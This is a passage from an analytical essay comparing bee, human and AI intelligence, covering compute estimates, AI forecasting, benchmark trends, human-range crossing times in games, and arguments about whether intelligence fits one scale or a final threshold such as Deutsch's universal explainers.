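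The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees trained with one picture of each kind, and each had made about 80 rewarded visits by the third day, when testing began. They chose the picture identical to the sample about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25 per cent. With new sets of pictures, they scored 62 and 61 per cent. In a harder test, the sample was familiar but the four choices were all new, so the bee had to find a different picture of the same kind. The bees scored about 60 per cent on this test too, without having been trained for it.

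Since the bees were no worse at matching categories than at matching identical pictures, something other than the categories probably lowered their score. Shor attributes this to their eyesight, and estimates that each picture looked to the bee like an image of 20 by 20 pixels. Zhang's team kept moving the pictures so that the bees could not memorise their positions. In a control with five identical pictures, the bees chose at random, which suggests that they were not smelling the sugar. The bees still earned sugar during the tests, so they could have learned during them. The researchers limited this by testing for about two visits at a time, with ordinary training in between.

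The machine was an image classifier that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of features and a simpler program to sort pictures by those features. It sorted images from CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in a hundred categories. In each test it had one example from each of five categories, while the bees had four categories. To make the scores comparable, Shor built a simple mathematical model and estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent with five categories.

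Published models scored between about 70 and 90 per cent on the CIFAR-FS task. Shor chose the least accurate, at 72.8 per cent, because it was closest to the bees. It was still more accurate than they were, so the two are only loosely matched for a comparison of computing. However, the bees' pictures may have been harder to tell apart, since the two kinds of flower look very similar.

### The two compute estimates

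Shor estimated the classifier's computing from a larger network of similar design, which uses about 500 million operations per picture. The classifier has 12 layers instead of 18, and its pictures are 32 pixels wide instead of 112:

500,000,000 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 27,000,000 operations.

The figure in the study is 20 million, partly because its formula mistakenly has 122 instead of 112. This error hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about the bee.

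Brains do not carry out arithmetic operations as computers do, so Shor estimated how many operations a computer would need to simulate a bee's brain well enough to perform the same tasks. Shor assumed one million neurons and one billion synapses, and took the figures for each neuron and synapse from a 2020 report by Carlsmith on the human brain, which gives wide ranges. A synapse passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to simulate. Working out when a neuron should fire takes between 100 and a million operations a second. About a third of the bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, structures involved in learning and vision, so Shor counted a third of the total. Shor also assumed that a bee spends five seconds on each choice.

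The middle column of the table follows Shor's central values. The outer columns put the ends of Carlsmith's ranges through the same steps.

| Operations | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, per second | 0.1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| Firing decisions, per second | 0.1 billion | 10 billion | 1,000 billion |
| One third of the total, per second | 0.07 billion | 4 billion | 370 billion |
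| Five seconds' worth | 0.3 billion | 20 billion | 1,800 billion |
| Divided by the classifier's 20 million | 17 | 1,000 | 92,000 |

The central estimate is that the classifier needed about 1,000 times less computing than the bee, but Carlsmith's ranges alone allow a ratio anywhere from 17 to 92,000. The five seconds assumed for the bee's decision is also a guess, which Shor calls somewhat arbitrary. If the bee decided in one second, the central ratio would fall to 200. Bee neurons may also work at a different rate from human ones. Still, the classifier used less computing than the bee even at the low estimate.

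The bees needed far less training. A classifier of this type practises on a very large number of few-shot tasks before it can learn new categories from one picture each. The bees had practised only on matching the same four pictures, and went on to match new pictures and then categories. Shor puts the difference at orders of magnitude. Evolution may have served as some of the bees' training, since their ancestors had been looking at plants for millions of years, though the bees were no better with flowers than with the other pictures. A commenter on the post pointed out that the study counts only the computing needed to give an answer, whereas most of the resources used for a machine-learning model go into training it.

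### What the result did to a forecast

Shor then reasoned that if machines need a thousandth of a bee's computing to match a bee, a transformative AI might need a thousandth of a human brain's. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ for the AI, compared with Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶. With the lower requirement and no other changes, the median year for transformative AI in Cotra's model moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor called this calculation very naive and advised moving the median only to about 2045.

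Shor also took the result as modest support for biological anchors, reasoning that a much larger discrepancy would have cast doubt on the method. The support is weak, because even the top of the new range is a hundred times lower than Cotra's central estimate, and a test that allows a discrepancy that large does not constrain the method much.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the comparison was biased in favour of the machine. The classifier does only one task, so it should need less computing than a bee, which uses the same brain and eyes to detect movement, judge distance and much else. Shah also suspected that bees would cope better with unfamiliar styles of image. And a bee that lands on the wrong picture may know the right answer but want to do something else. Shor had acknowledged the problem of the bee's many tasks, thanking Shah and Carl Shulman for raising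 it, but did not know how to adjust for it.

Shah guessed that the correction should be a factor of about 50, so a transformative AI would need 1,000 / 50 = 20 times less computing than a human brain. He thought specialisation would save less computing for a transformative AI than for an image classifier, because transformative work probably requires a fairly broad understanding of the world. Like Shor, he estimated that the forecast would become about 2045. Their agreement is partly a coincidence, since Shah changed the ratio, while Shor kept it but gave it little weight.

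These forecasts are all now out of date. In 2022, Cotra brought her own median forecast forward to about 2040. Forecasters have since relied more on measurements of what AI systems can do, which require no estimate of how much a brain computes. Faster growth in computing has also made the size of the anchor less important. In Cotra's model, cutting the required compute a thousandfold brought the date forward by about fifteen years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grows a thousandfold in three years, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. More computing would not solve a problem raised by another commenter on Shor's post, who pointed out that Cotra's method assumes researchers will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware is available, even though progress on basic algorithms is hard to predict.

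### Measuring a gap on one task

Shor's factor of 1,000 has a unit and a true zero, which most versions of the comparison with bees lack. It compares how much computing each side uses for roughly equal performance on one task. It doesn't measure how much better either side could become, and it doesn't apply to other tasks. The same kind of calculation for addition puts a computer ahead of a person by a factor of quadrillions. Lemire knew of no software to compare with the bee at finding flowers and flying home.

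Whether the machine or the bee is ahead also depends on the measure. In this study, the machine was ahead on accuracy and computing, while the bees were ahead on training and the range of their other abilities. Combining these measures into a single figure would require deciding how many operations a training task is worth and how much credit to give bees for abilities the test didn't use.

A reader who commented on the study proposed a different test, combining many algorithms to see how much of a bee's behaviour they could reproduce together, for instance in a drone that acted like a bee. This would come closer to what people usually mean when they compare the abilities of two kinds of mind. It would produce a list of things the drone could and couldn't do rather than a ratio.

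## Placing animals, humans and AI on one scale of intelligence

Many comparisons of AI with people and animals place them on a drawn line, with a mouse near one end, a person further along and a future AI beyond the person. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. His version implies a forecast of AI progress that can be checked against records going back to the 1950s. Other writers reject the line because they think intelligence is too varied to fit on a single scale.

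### Yudkowsky's scale

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two diagrams. The first shows the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from "village idiot" to Einstein. The second shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right, with the two humans next to each other.

Yudkowsky places humans close together on the scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees much further away, because of how their brains are designed. Every person has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to tweaks to an engine. He thinks the difference in design between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's is far greater. But a mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so we can't judge how far apart two minds are from a list of the parts their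 brains share.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had always imagined that end of the line as the place for science-fiction minds, such as a computer the size of Jupiter. He concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, so his essay gives no evidence of how far the line extends beyond Einstein.

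Yudkowsky's essay contains no dates, but the blogger Scott Alexander spelled out the forecast in 2017. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, someone who pictures the steps as equal would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day, and there would be no reason for progress to stop there. The forecast also assumes that the time researchers need to improve an AI is proportional to the distance between brain designs.

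### How long AI took to cross the human range

The human range is the span of ability between the least and the most able humans at a task. Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he compared it with records Grace had collected for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo, which made a large jump.

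AI Impacts later worked out more careful dates for when AI crossed the human range in particular games. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800, typical of a human beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating before or since. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than thirty years for Go. For checkers, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* counts from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur to one that beat the second-highest-rated player in history.

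AI crossed the range of human performance much more quickly in recognising pictures. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people got between 74 and 89 per cent right, and the better of two trained people got about 95 per cent.

| Task | AI enters the human range | AI reaches the top or passes it | Years |
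|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Checkers | 1952 | 1994 | about 40 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | not given | not given | about 20 |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI's progress in chess was almost the reverse of what Yudkowsky's scale suggests. The first complete chess program seems to have played at beginner level, so AI spent almost no time below the human range and half a century inside it. ImageNet fits his scale better, since AI spent at least 14 years below the human range and three inside it. But few people practise sorting ImageNet pictures, so the best human in the comparison was only one well-prepared volunteer. If millions of people competed at it, as they do at chess, the top of the human range would probably be higher.

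Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human player. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 points a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. The highest human rating is 2882, so the program led by 676 points, about a third of the gap between a beginner and a champion. In the rating system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a 676-point lead to odds of about 49 to one. The comparison is rough because people and machines have separate rating lists, but chess is one of the few cases where anyone can measure how far a machine has gone beyond the human range.

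### Why the crossing might be slow

The first of several explanations Alexander considered was Grace's own. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one might have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could mend in an afternoon. But an inventor who has just built a first car that crawls may be two centuries away from a rocket car. Likewise, people may share the same brain design, with some having faulty copies of it. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve the design.

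If so, we can't infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts concludes that we can't infer a slow crossing either, because variation among people tells us little about the pace of AI. Alexander thought the explanation left too much out. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

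He next suggested that evolution did not build brains for chess. A child might own an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. If she builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game, it will be extremely slow however powerful the computer is. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while the best players use more of what their brains can do. This would explain why AI crossed the human range so much faster on pictures, since evolution did build brains to see. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which also relies on sight and movement. In 2017, he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

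Another possibility is that AI is never really at a human level. A program might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and its average might happen to fall inside the human range. Alexander found it surprising that the average would fall there so often. Several readers answered that people arrange contests only where both sides have a chance, so nobody holds a spreadsheet contest between humans and computers. Another reader pointed out that this explains why we see AI in the human range at all, but not why it stays there for decades.

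Last, he suggested that the human range really is wide. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained 4 points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years, but would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Some evidence from performance also suggests a wide range. AI Impacts mentions a year of the Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that on many tasks the typical practitioner is close to a beginner.

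The closest real measure Alexander could find was the encephalisation quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees therefore score five times as high as mice, while humans score only three times as high as chimpanzees. But measured in points, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger, at five points against two. Alexander didn't know which comparison to use, and the data don't settle it.

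There is also a problem with using time as the test. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range:

years to cross = width of the range / progress per year.

Fifty years of computer chess could mean that the human range is wide or that computers improved slowly. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates the spread of human IQs, about 45 points either side of the average, with close to a hundredfold increase in effective training compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI would cross that range in about two years. A fast crossing would not show that Yudkowsky was right to put all humans in one spot, because a hundredfold range is wide by most standards.

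### Test results from 2025 and 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon: how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the horizon of the people METR paid to do the tasks at about an hour and a half. By that standard, AI passed the typical participant during 2025. By February 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 12 hours.

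The essay also mentions that METR's own engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as the hired testers. If we treat that factor of ten as the width of the human range, AI needs 3.3 doublings to cross it. That would take about ten months at METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, so the crossing would take about thirteen. These estimates are very rough, because the engineers were working on code they knew, and someone who works ten times as fast can't necessarily finish tasks ten times as long. Still, both are far shorter than the half-century that the crossing took in chess.

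METR can no longer follow the trend with its current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has reached at least 16 hours. The tasks are also mostly in software, research engineering and computer security, and they are tidier than most real work.

The comparison with bees needs a ratio of ability. Time horizons can be compared as ratios because they have a unit and a true zero, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives reasons not to read those ratios as ratios of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 293. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would be a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people would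 believe.

Another measure is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 more tasks in every hundred, so the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is a factor of 200 in time horizon but about 46 percentage points in tasks completed. People's completion times also vary by large factors. A mathematics student may finish in an hour what would take a newcomer weeks with the textbooks, and we don't usually conclude that the student is hundreds of times more intelligent.

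The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 125.8 for GPT-4, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 167 for OpenAI's current flagship model. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. To produce these numbers, Epoch assumes that a model's score on a test depends on its capability C, the test's difficulty D, and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, a:

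score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With the slope a set to 1, a model one unit below the difficulty of the test scores 27 per cent, a model level with it scores 50 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. The distances between models therefore depend on the choice of curve. Other curves can fit the same results about as well, and would put the models in nearly the same order but at different distances. The zero is arbitrary too. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. Because the index is based on the scores of about 200 models rather than people, it can't show when AI crosses the human range.

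Epoch and METR both found that AI progress became faster in 2024, but the two findings may not be independent evidence, because the tests may share a flaw. Many of the newer tests require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 95 per cent triples its success rate to 36 per cent. Introducing such tests would therefore make measured progress speed up even if the models were improving at a steady rate.

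Scores rose faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, April revision), 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*), and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). These are the scores the foundation treats as comparable. Also in September, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that manages the model's context using features OpenAI designed, so some of what the test measures lies outside the model.

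AI scores in mathematics rose in a similar way. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), the best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a score of 50 per cent on this test means a model has solved half the problems, not that it has half of some underlying mathematical ability.

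Recent crossings have taken months or a few years, where older ones took decades, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's scale. But spending on AI has also risen enormously, and test designers tend to pick problems that current models just fail to solve. Either could produce a fast rise even across a wide range. The same results show that AI's abilities are uneven. In a single month, one model solved nearly all of a set of problems that most mathematicians could not attempt, but scored less than two-thirds, on the comparable measure, on puzzles that ordinary people can do.

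### The objection that no single scale exists

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human can match. Kelly compares ranking intelligence on a single scale to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists have dropped that picture because every species alive today has an equally long history of successful reproduction. If intelligence fit on a single scale, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but nobody has the evidence to do so.

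Kelly also thinks that no single AI will do everything better than humans do. He argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once, so a general-purpose mind should perform worse than specialised ones. He points out that machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This argument is weaker for software than for machinery, because a language model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and anyone competing with it has to compete with the two combined.

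His 2017 claim that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and not its intelligence, was better supported. METR has since published a measure of AI performance, the horizon, that doubles every few months, though he would dispute that it measures intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, a well-known forecaster of rapid progress, had told him that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in computing. That description is consistent with the number of METR's tasks that AI completes, which rises much more steadily than the horizon.

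Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, objects to diagrams like Yudkowsky's, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. The chatbot could write code and speak dozens of languages, but when Expertium asked for exactly 269 words, it produced 401. No person has ever had such a mixture of abilities, and Expertium could not imagine an upbringing that would produce it. A commenter extended the point to animals, saying that a chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic human at choosing a safe route through the trees. The commenter also asked where bees should go on the curve, since they can count to four or five and some mammals and very young children can't.

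In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Every system, humans included, succeeds in some environments and fails in others. Our plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't detect electric fields in water as some fish can. To give a system one score, somebody has to divide the goals and environments into types, weight each type by importance, and add up the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no division and no set of weights is the correct one. A system might score 3.56 on one scoring model, but there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

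If a single ability lay behind all the others, the choice of weights would make little difference. Psychologists have some reason to believe that humans have such an ability, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this is at best a fact about one species. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody concludes that they can handle as wide a range of situations as a person with the same score. Different species are good at different things, and their abilities are poorly correlated. The human pattern can't serve as the standard either, because it reflects what our ancestors happened to need. For example, we find it easier to learn a language than to do abstract logic.

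They therefore call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning only that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours, as an octopus's is to a lesser degree. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after researchers alter it too slightly for a person to notice. Later experiments found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see, which weakens critics' claim that such mistakes prove the classifiers never understood anything. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats that as proof that humans lack general intelligence. So a ridiculous mistake or a brilliant result on one test doesn't show whether an AI is below or above us.

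This affects forecasts as well as rankings. Anyone who graphs exponential growth in intelligence needs a vertical axis and, if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, has to invent one. Users of the Legg-Hutter score don't have to choose a weight for each task, but giving simpler tasks more weight is still a choice.

### How the weights change the ranking

Where an animal, human or AI falls on a single scale depends heavily on the weights, as the example below shows. The scores are invented, and the AI is a language model with a clumsy robot arm.

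| Task | Bee | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flowers and flying home | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooking dinner in a strange kitchen | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Drafting a lease | 0 | 6 | 10 |

To get an overall score, we multiply each result by the weight of its task and add the three products. We change only the weights, not the scores in the first table.

| Weights (flowers, dinner, lease) | Bee | Human | AI | Order |
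|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.7 | Human, AI, bee |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 | Bee, human, AI |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 8.1 | AI, human, bee |

A beekeeper, a restaurant owner and a lawyer could each argue for a different row. Only the last row ranks AI above humans and humans above bees, as the comparison with bees assumes. In that row, the human scores six times as high as the bee, but the AI scores only 1.35 times as high as the human.

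### Being better at nearly everything

The ranking in this example changes with the weights because each of the three is best at something. Suppose that a later AI scores 6 at finding flowers, 10 at cooking and 60 at drafting leases. It beats the human's 3, 9 and 6 on every task, so it ranks above the human whatever the weights are. In this kind of ranking, which mathematicians call a partial order, one system ranks above another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. If each is better at some task, neither ranks above the other. Ranking systems this way requires no common scale or weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument does not count against the claim that an AI could exceed humans in this sense.

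No single ratio describes how much more intelligent the later AI is than the human, because the ratio depends on the task. The AI is twice as good at finding flowers, 1.1 times as good at cooking and ten times as good at leases. Its overall score can be anything from 1.1 to 10 times the human's, depending on how the tasks are weighted, and is 4.2 times the human's with equal weights. The ratio between the human and the bee is even less well defined. It is 0.3 for finding flowers, but can't be calculated for the other two tasks because the bee scores zero on them.

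By this test, humans do not rank above bees, because a bee finds flowers and flies home better than any person can unaided. An AI that beat people at everything would have a more complete lead over us than we have over bees. That lead could still be small if the AI were only slightly better at each task.

In practice, the claim is usually that AI will be better at nearly everything, which requires some agreement on how to weight the tasks. Suppose the later AI can't fly and scores 0 on finding flowers. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the AI still beats the human until finding flowers carries about 90 per cent of the total, a weighting most people would call eccentric. "Nearly everything" also depends on how we count tasks. If we split foraging into nine hundred skills, one for each kind of flower, the AI becomes worse than a bee at nearly everything. A lead on every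 task would hold however we counted them, so the word "virtually" in most definitions of superintelligence leaves room for argument.

Commenters on Expertium's post disagreed about whether this matters. One expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so that a single line would describe the change well enough. That forecast still has more than three years to run. The same commenter gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which was already available, and it succeeded. Expertium replied that the line would still describe the trend badly, even if AI did surpass people broadly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our brains and AI systems work differently. But nobody has shown that a difference in design must leave us ahead at anything in particular, and two of the failures on Expertium's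 list, the word count and finishing a Pokémon game, were already out of date or soon would be.

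## Whether the step from animal to human minds can happen again

An AI that beat people at every task might still do only the kinds of thing that people do, faster and with fewer mistakes. The comparison with bees suggests that an AI could also do things that people could never do, just as no bee could follow a proof or read a contract however long it had. Some writers accept that people exceed bees in this way but deny that anything could exceed people in the same way. They think our ancestors crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. Some say this threshold was the ability to learn anything that can be learned, while others say it was language and the culture it makes possible.

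### Universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch, who founded the quantum theory of computation, rejects the worry that AGIs might become so good at thinking that "humans would be to them as insects are to humans". He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, except where they lack the speed or memory, and that technology can make up for both.

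Deutsch calls such minds "universal explainers", and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person". He counts as a person any being that can create explanations, so an AGI would be a person too. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, a good explanation must account for what we observe and be hard to vary, because a theory that could be adjusted to fit anything explains nothing.

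He also concludes from this premise that AGI is possible. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that a computer can in principle imitate any physical object in as much detail as we like, and a brain is a physical object. The same principle therefore implies that machines can catch up with us but can't become a higher kind of thinker.

Interviewing Deutsch in *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) suggested that a superintelligent alien might be no better at explaining the universe to us than we would be at teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that a chicken's neurons are not much slower than ours, so it must lack either the memory or the right knowledge, including the knowledge of how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain has enough memory. In principle, microscopic surgery could give it the missing knowledge and make the chimpanzee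 a person. If the alien's explanation took up a terabyte and our brains held only 100 gigabytes, we could add storage, as people have done since they invented writing.

Other writers make a similar claim about learning, and place the threshold somewhere between the honeybee and the human. They describe the human brain as a universal learner, able to learn anything learnable given enough time and aids such as paper. They argue that concepts seem too hard for anyone only when they don't fit into working memory, which paper can extend. On this view, an ordinary person is closer in kind to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee. A future AI might think faster, recall more and follow many trains of thought at once, but it would have no new ability comparable to language or abstract thought.

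### The analogy with Turing machines

The argument's idea of a final threshold comes from computer science. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. To check whether every opening bracket in a line of text has a closing one, it must keep count of the brackets still open. A machine with a hundred states will therefore fail on some line with a hundred or fewer opening brackets, and a machine with more states will still fail on some longer line. A Turing machine, the imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, also has an unlimited tape to write on, so it can check a line of any length.

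Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can compute anything that any other Turing machine can, if a description of the other machine is written on its tape. Extra tapes or faster parts save time but don't let it compute anything new, and nobody has found a physical device that can compute something it can't. So once a computer is universal, there is no higher step in what it can compute.

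People have taken this step too, at least in the sense that anyone who can follow simple instructions and has enough paper can carry out a program by hand. The image classifier that Shor compared with bees needs about 27 million operations for each picture. A person who did one operation a second for eight hours a day would do 28,800 a day:

27,000,000 / 28,800 ≈ 940 days.

After about two years and seven months, this person would reach the same answer as the machine, without necessarily knowing that the numbers represented a picture. The analogy is weak here because universality guarantees that we could carry out an AI's computations, but Deutsch's argument also requires that we be able to understand its thoughts. A clerk could work through every step of an AI's discovery in physics without learning any physics.

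Universality in Turing's sense also doesn't distinguish people from insects. It takes so little machinery that an ant's nervous system may have it, if we ignore limits of time and memory, yet nobody can teach an ant to run a program. Defenders reply that universal learning depends on the brain's software, and that ants lack the right software. This may be right, but Turing's proof doesn't cover learning, and nobody has given a comparable proof that universal learners exist or that nothing could learn more than they can. Strictly speaking, no finite object is a universal computer, because some programs are too big for it.

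### Who counts as universal

Critics of the argument ask at what IQ universality begins. Some people never understand decimals, however long they study. If everyone is a universal learner, even these people could invent quantum physics, given a laptop and a life without ageing. If only some people are, a sharp boundary must separate two people of nearly equal ability. And if universality is a matter of degree, an AI might have more of it than the smartest human.

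Harris raised a version of this objection. He imagined that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. He thought these descendants would have no internet and probably no concept of computation, so they could never discover the principle that supposedly puts all knowledge within their reach. Deutsch rejected the premise because he regards IQ as a kind of knowledge, which the next generation could acquire from its culture.

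Harris then asked Deutsch to imagine seven billion people, none of whom could begin to follow Turing's work. Deutsch said that something like this had happened for almost all of human existence. He said people had the capacity to do everything we do now, but their culture prevented them from using it. His answer is consistent, but it makes his claim very hard to test. If someone never learns calculus, Deutsch can always blame missing knowledge or a bad culture. By his own standard, an explanation that can account for any failure is a poor one.

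Another reply is that a chimpanzee watching an ant, before there were any humans, could have made the same argument. It could use tools and solve problems that no ant could, but had no way to imagine what it was missing. Unlike the chimpanzee, we have a theory of computation and can at least state the claim. But there may be tasks that only a mind above the human range can do, and *Solve major open problems in physics/computer science/mathematics/other quantitative fields* points out that we wouldn't even recognise such tasks as possible.

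### A theory too long to learn

Deutsch treats speed and memory as minor qualifications, but they can put a subject permanently out of reach. Imagine a theory in which each result depends on earlier ones, so that nobody can understand the last result without working through two million pages. A diligent reader gets through 20 pages a day, 300 days a year, or 6,000 pages a year:

2,000,000 / 6,000 ≈ 333 years.

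Suppose a theory were so long that a person could read only 15 per cent of it in a career of fifty years. Seven readers could share the pages, but then no one would understand how the parts fit together. An AI that read a thousand times as fast would finish in four months. People could understand any single page but never the whole theory, so they would have to take its conclusions on trust.

One could reply that explanations get shorter as knowledge improves, though this isn't guaranteed. Arabic numerals made multiplication easy enough for children, although few of us could have invented them. Someone might similarly find a way to explain the two-million-page theory in two hundred pages. However, logicians have proved that in any fixed system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

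Deutsch's own reply is that people can improve their brains. Harris imagined AI systems that think a million times as fast as we do, and so would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch answered that they would first have to get one year ahead, and that people would be able to use the same technology in brain implants. Harris asked what would happen if superhuman AI were easier to build than the implants. Deutsch found this a bit implausible, but gave no reason from the theory of computation to exclude it. So the last step of his argument, that technology can equalise speed and memory, is a forecast about engineering.

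Accuracy can matter as much as speed. Mistakes add up over a long series of steps, as in the tests discussed earlier, so a planner who gets 95 per cent of steps right will almost never complete a hundred-step plan. A far more accurate planner could complete a million-step plan, even though both can do each individual step.

If Deutsch is right, a person with unlimited time, paper and patience could grasp every truth. Much of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence would still be possible. Bostrom defines "quality superintelligence" by tasks that humans can't do in practice, and understanding the two-million-page theory is such a task. There could also be large gaps between AI and humans in computing resources, tasks performed and power over the world.

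Even if general intelligence is something a mind either has or lacks, AI might not suddenly leap past humans when it crosses that threshold. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* points out that, on this view, the human brain would be a general intelligence running on limited hardware. The first AI to cross the threshold would also have limited hardware, so it might be at or below human level. In that case, its developers would have a chance to test it and correct their mistakes.

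### Language and culture

A common argument for a large gap above us starts from the gap below. Humans can build computers and send things into space, and animals can't, so the range of possible intelligence must be wide. It would be surprising if humans happened to be at the top of it, so AI can probably go much further. The argument from language and culture challenges the first step:

1. Children who grew up among animals, without human company, were not obviously better at solving problems than animals are.
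2. Only humans have complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and build on what earlier generations knew.
3. This would give humans an enormous advantage even if each of them were no cleverer than an ape.
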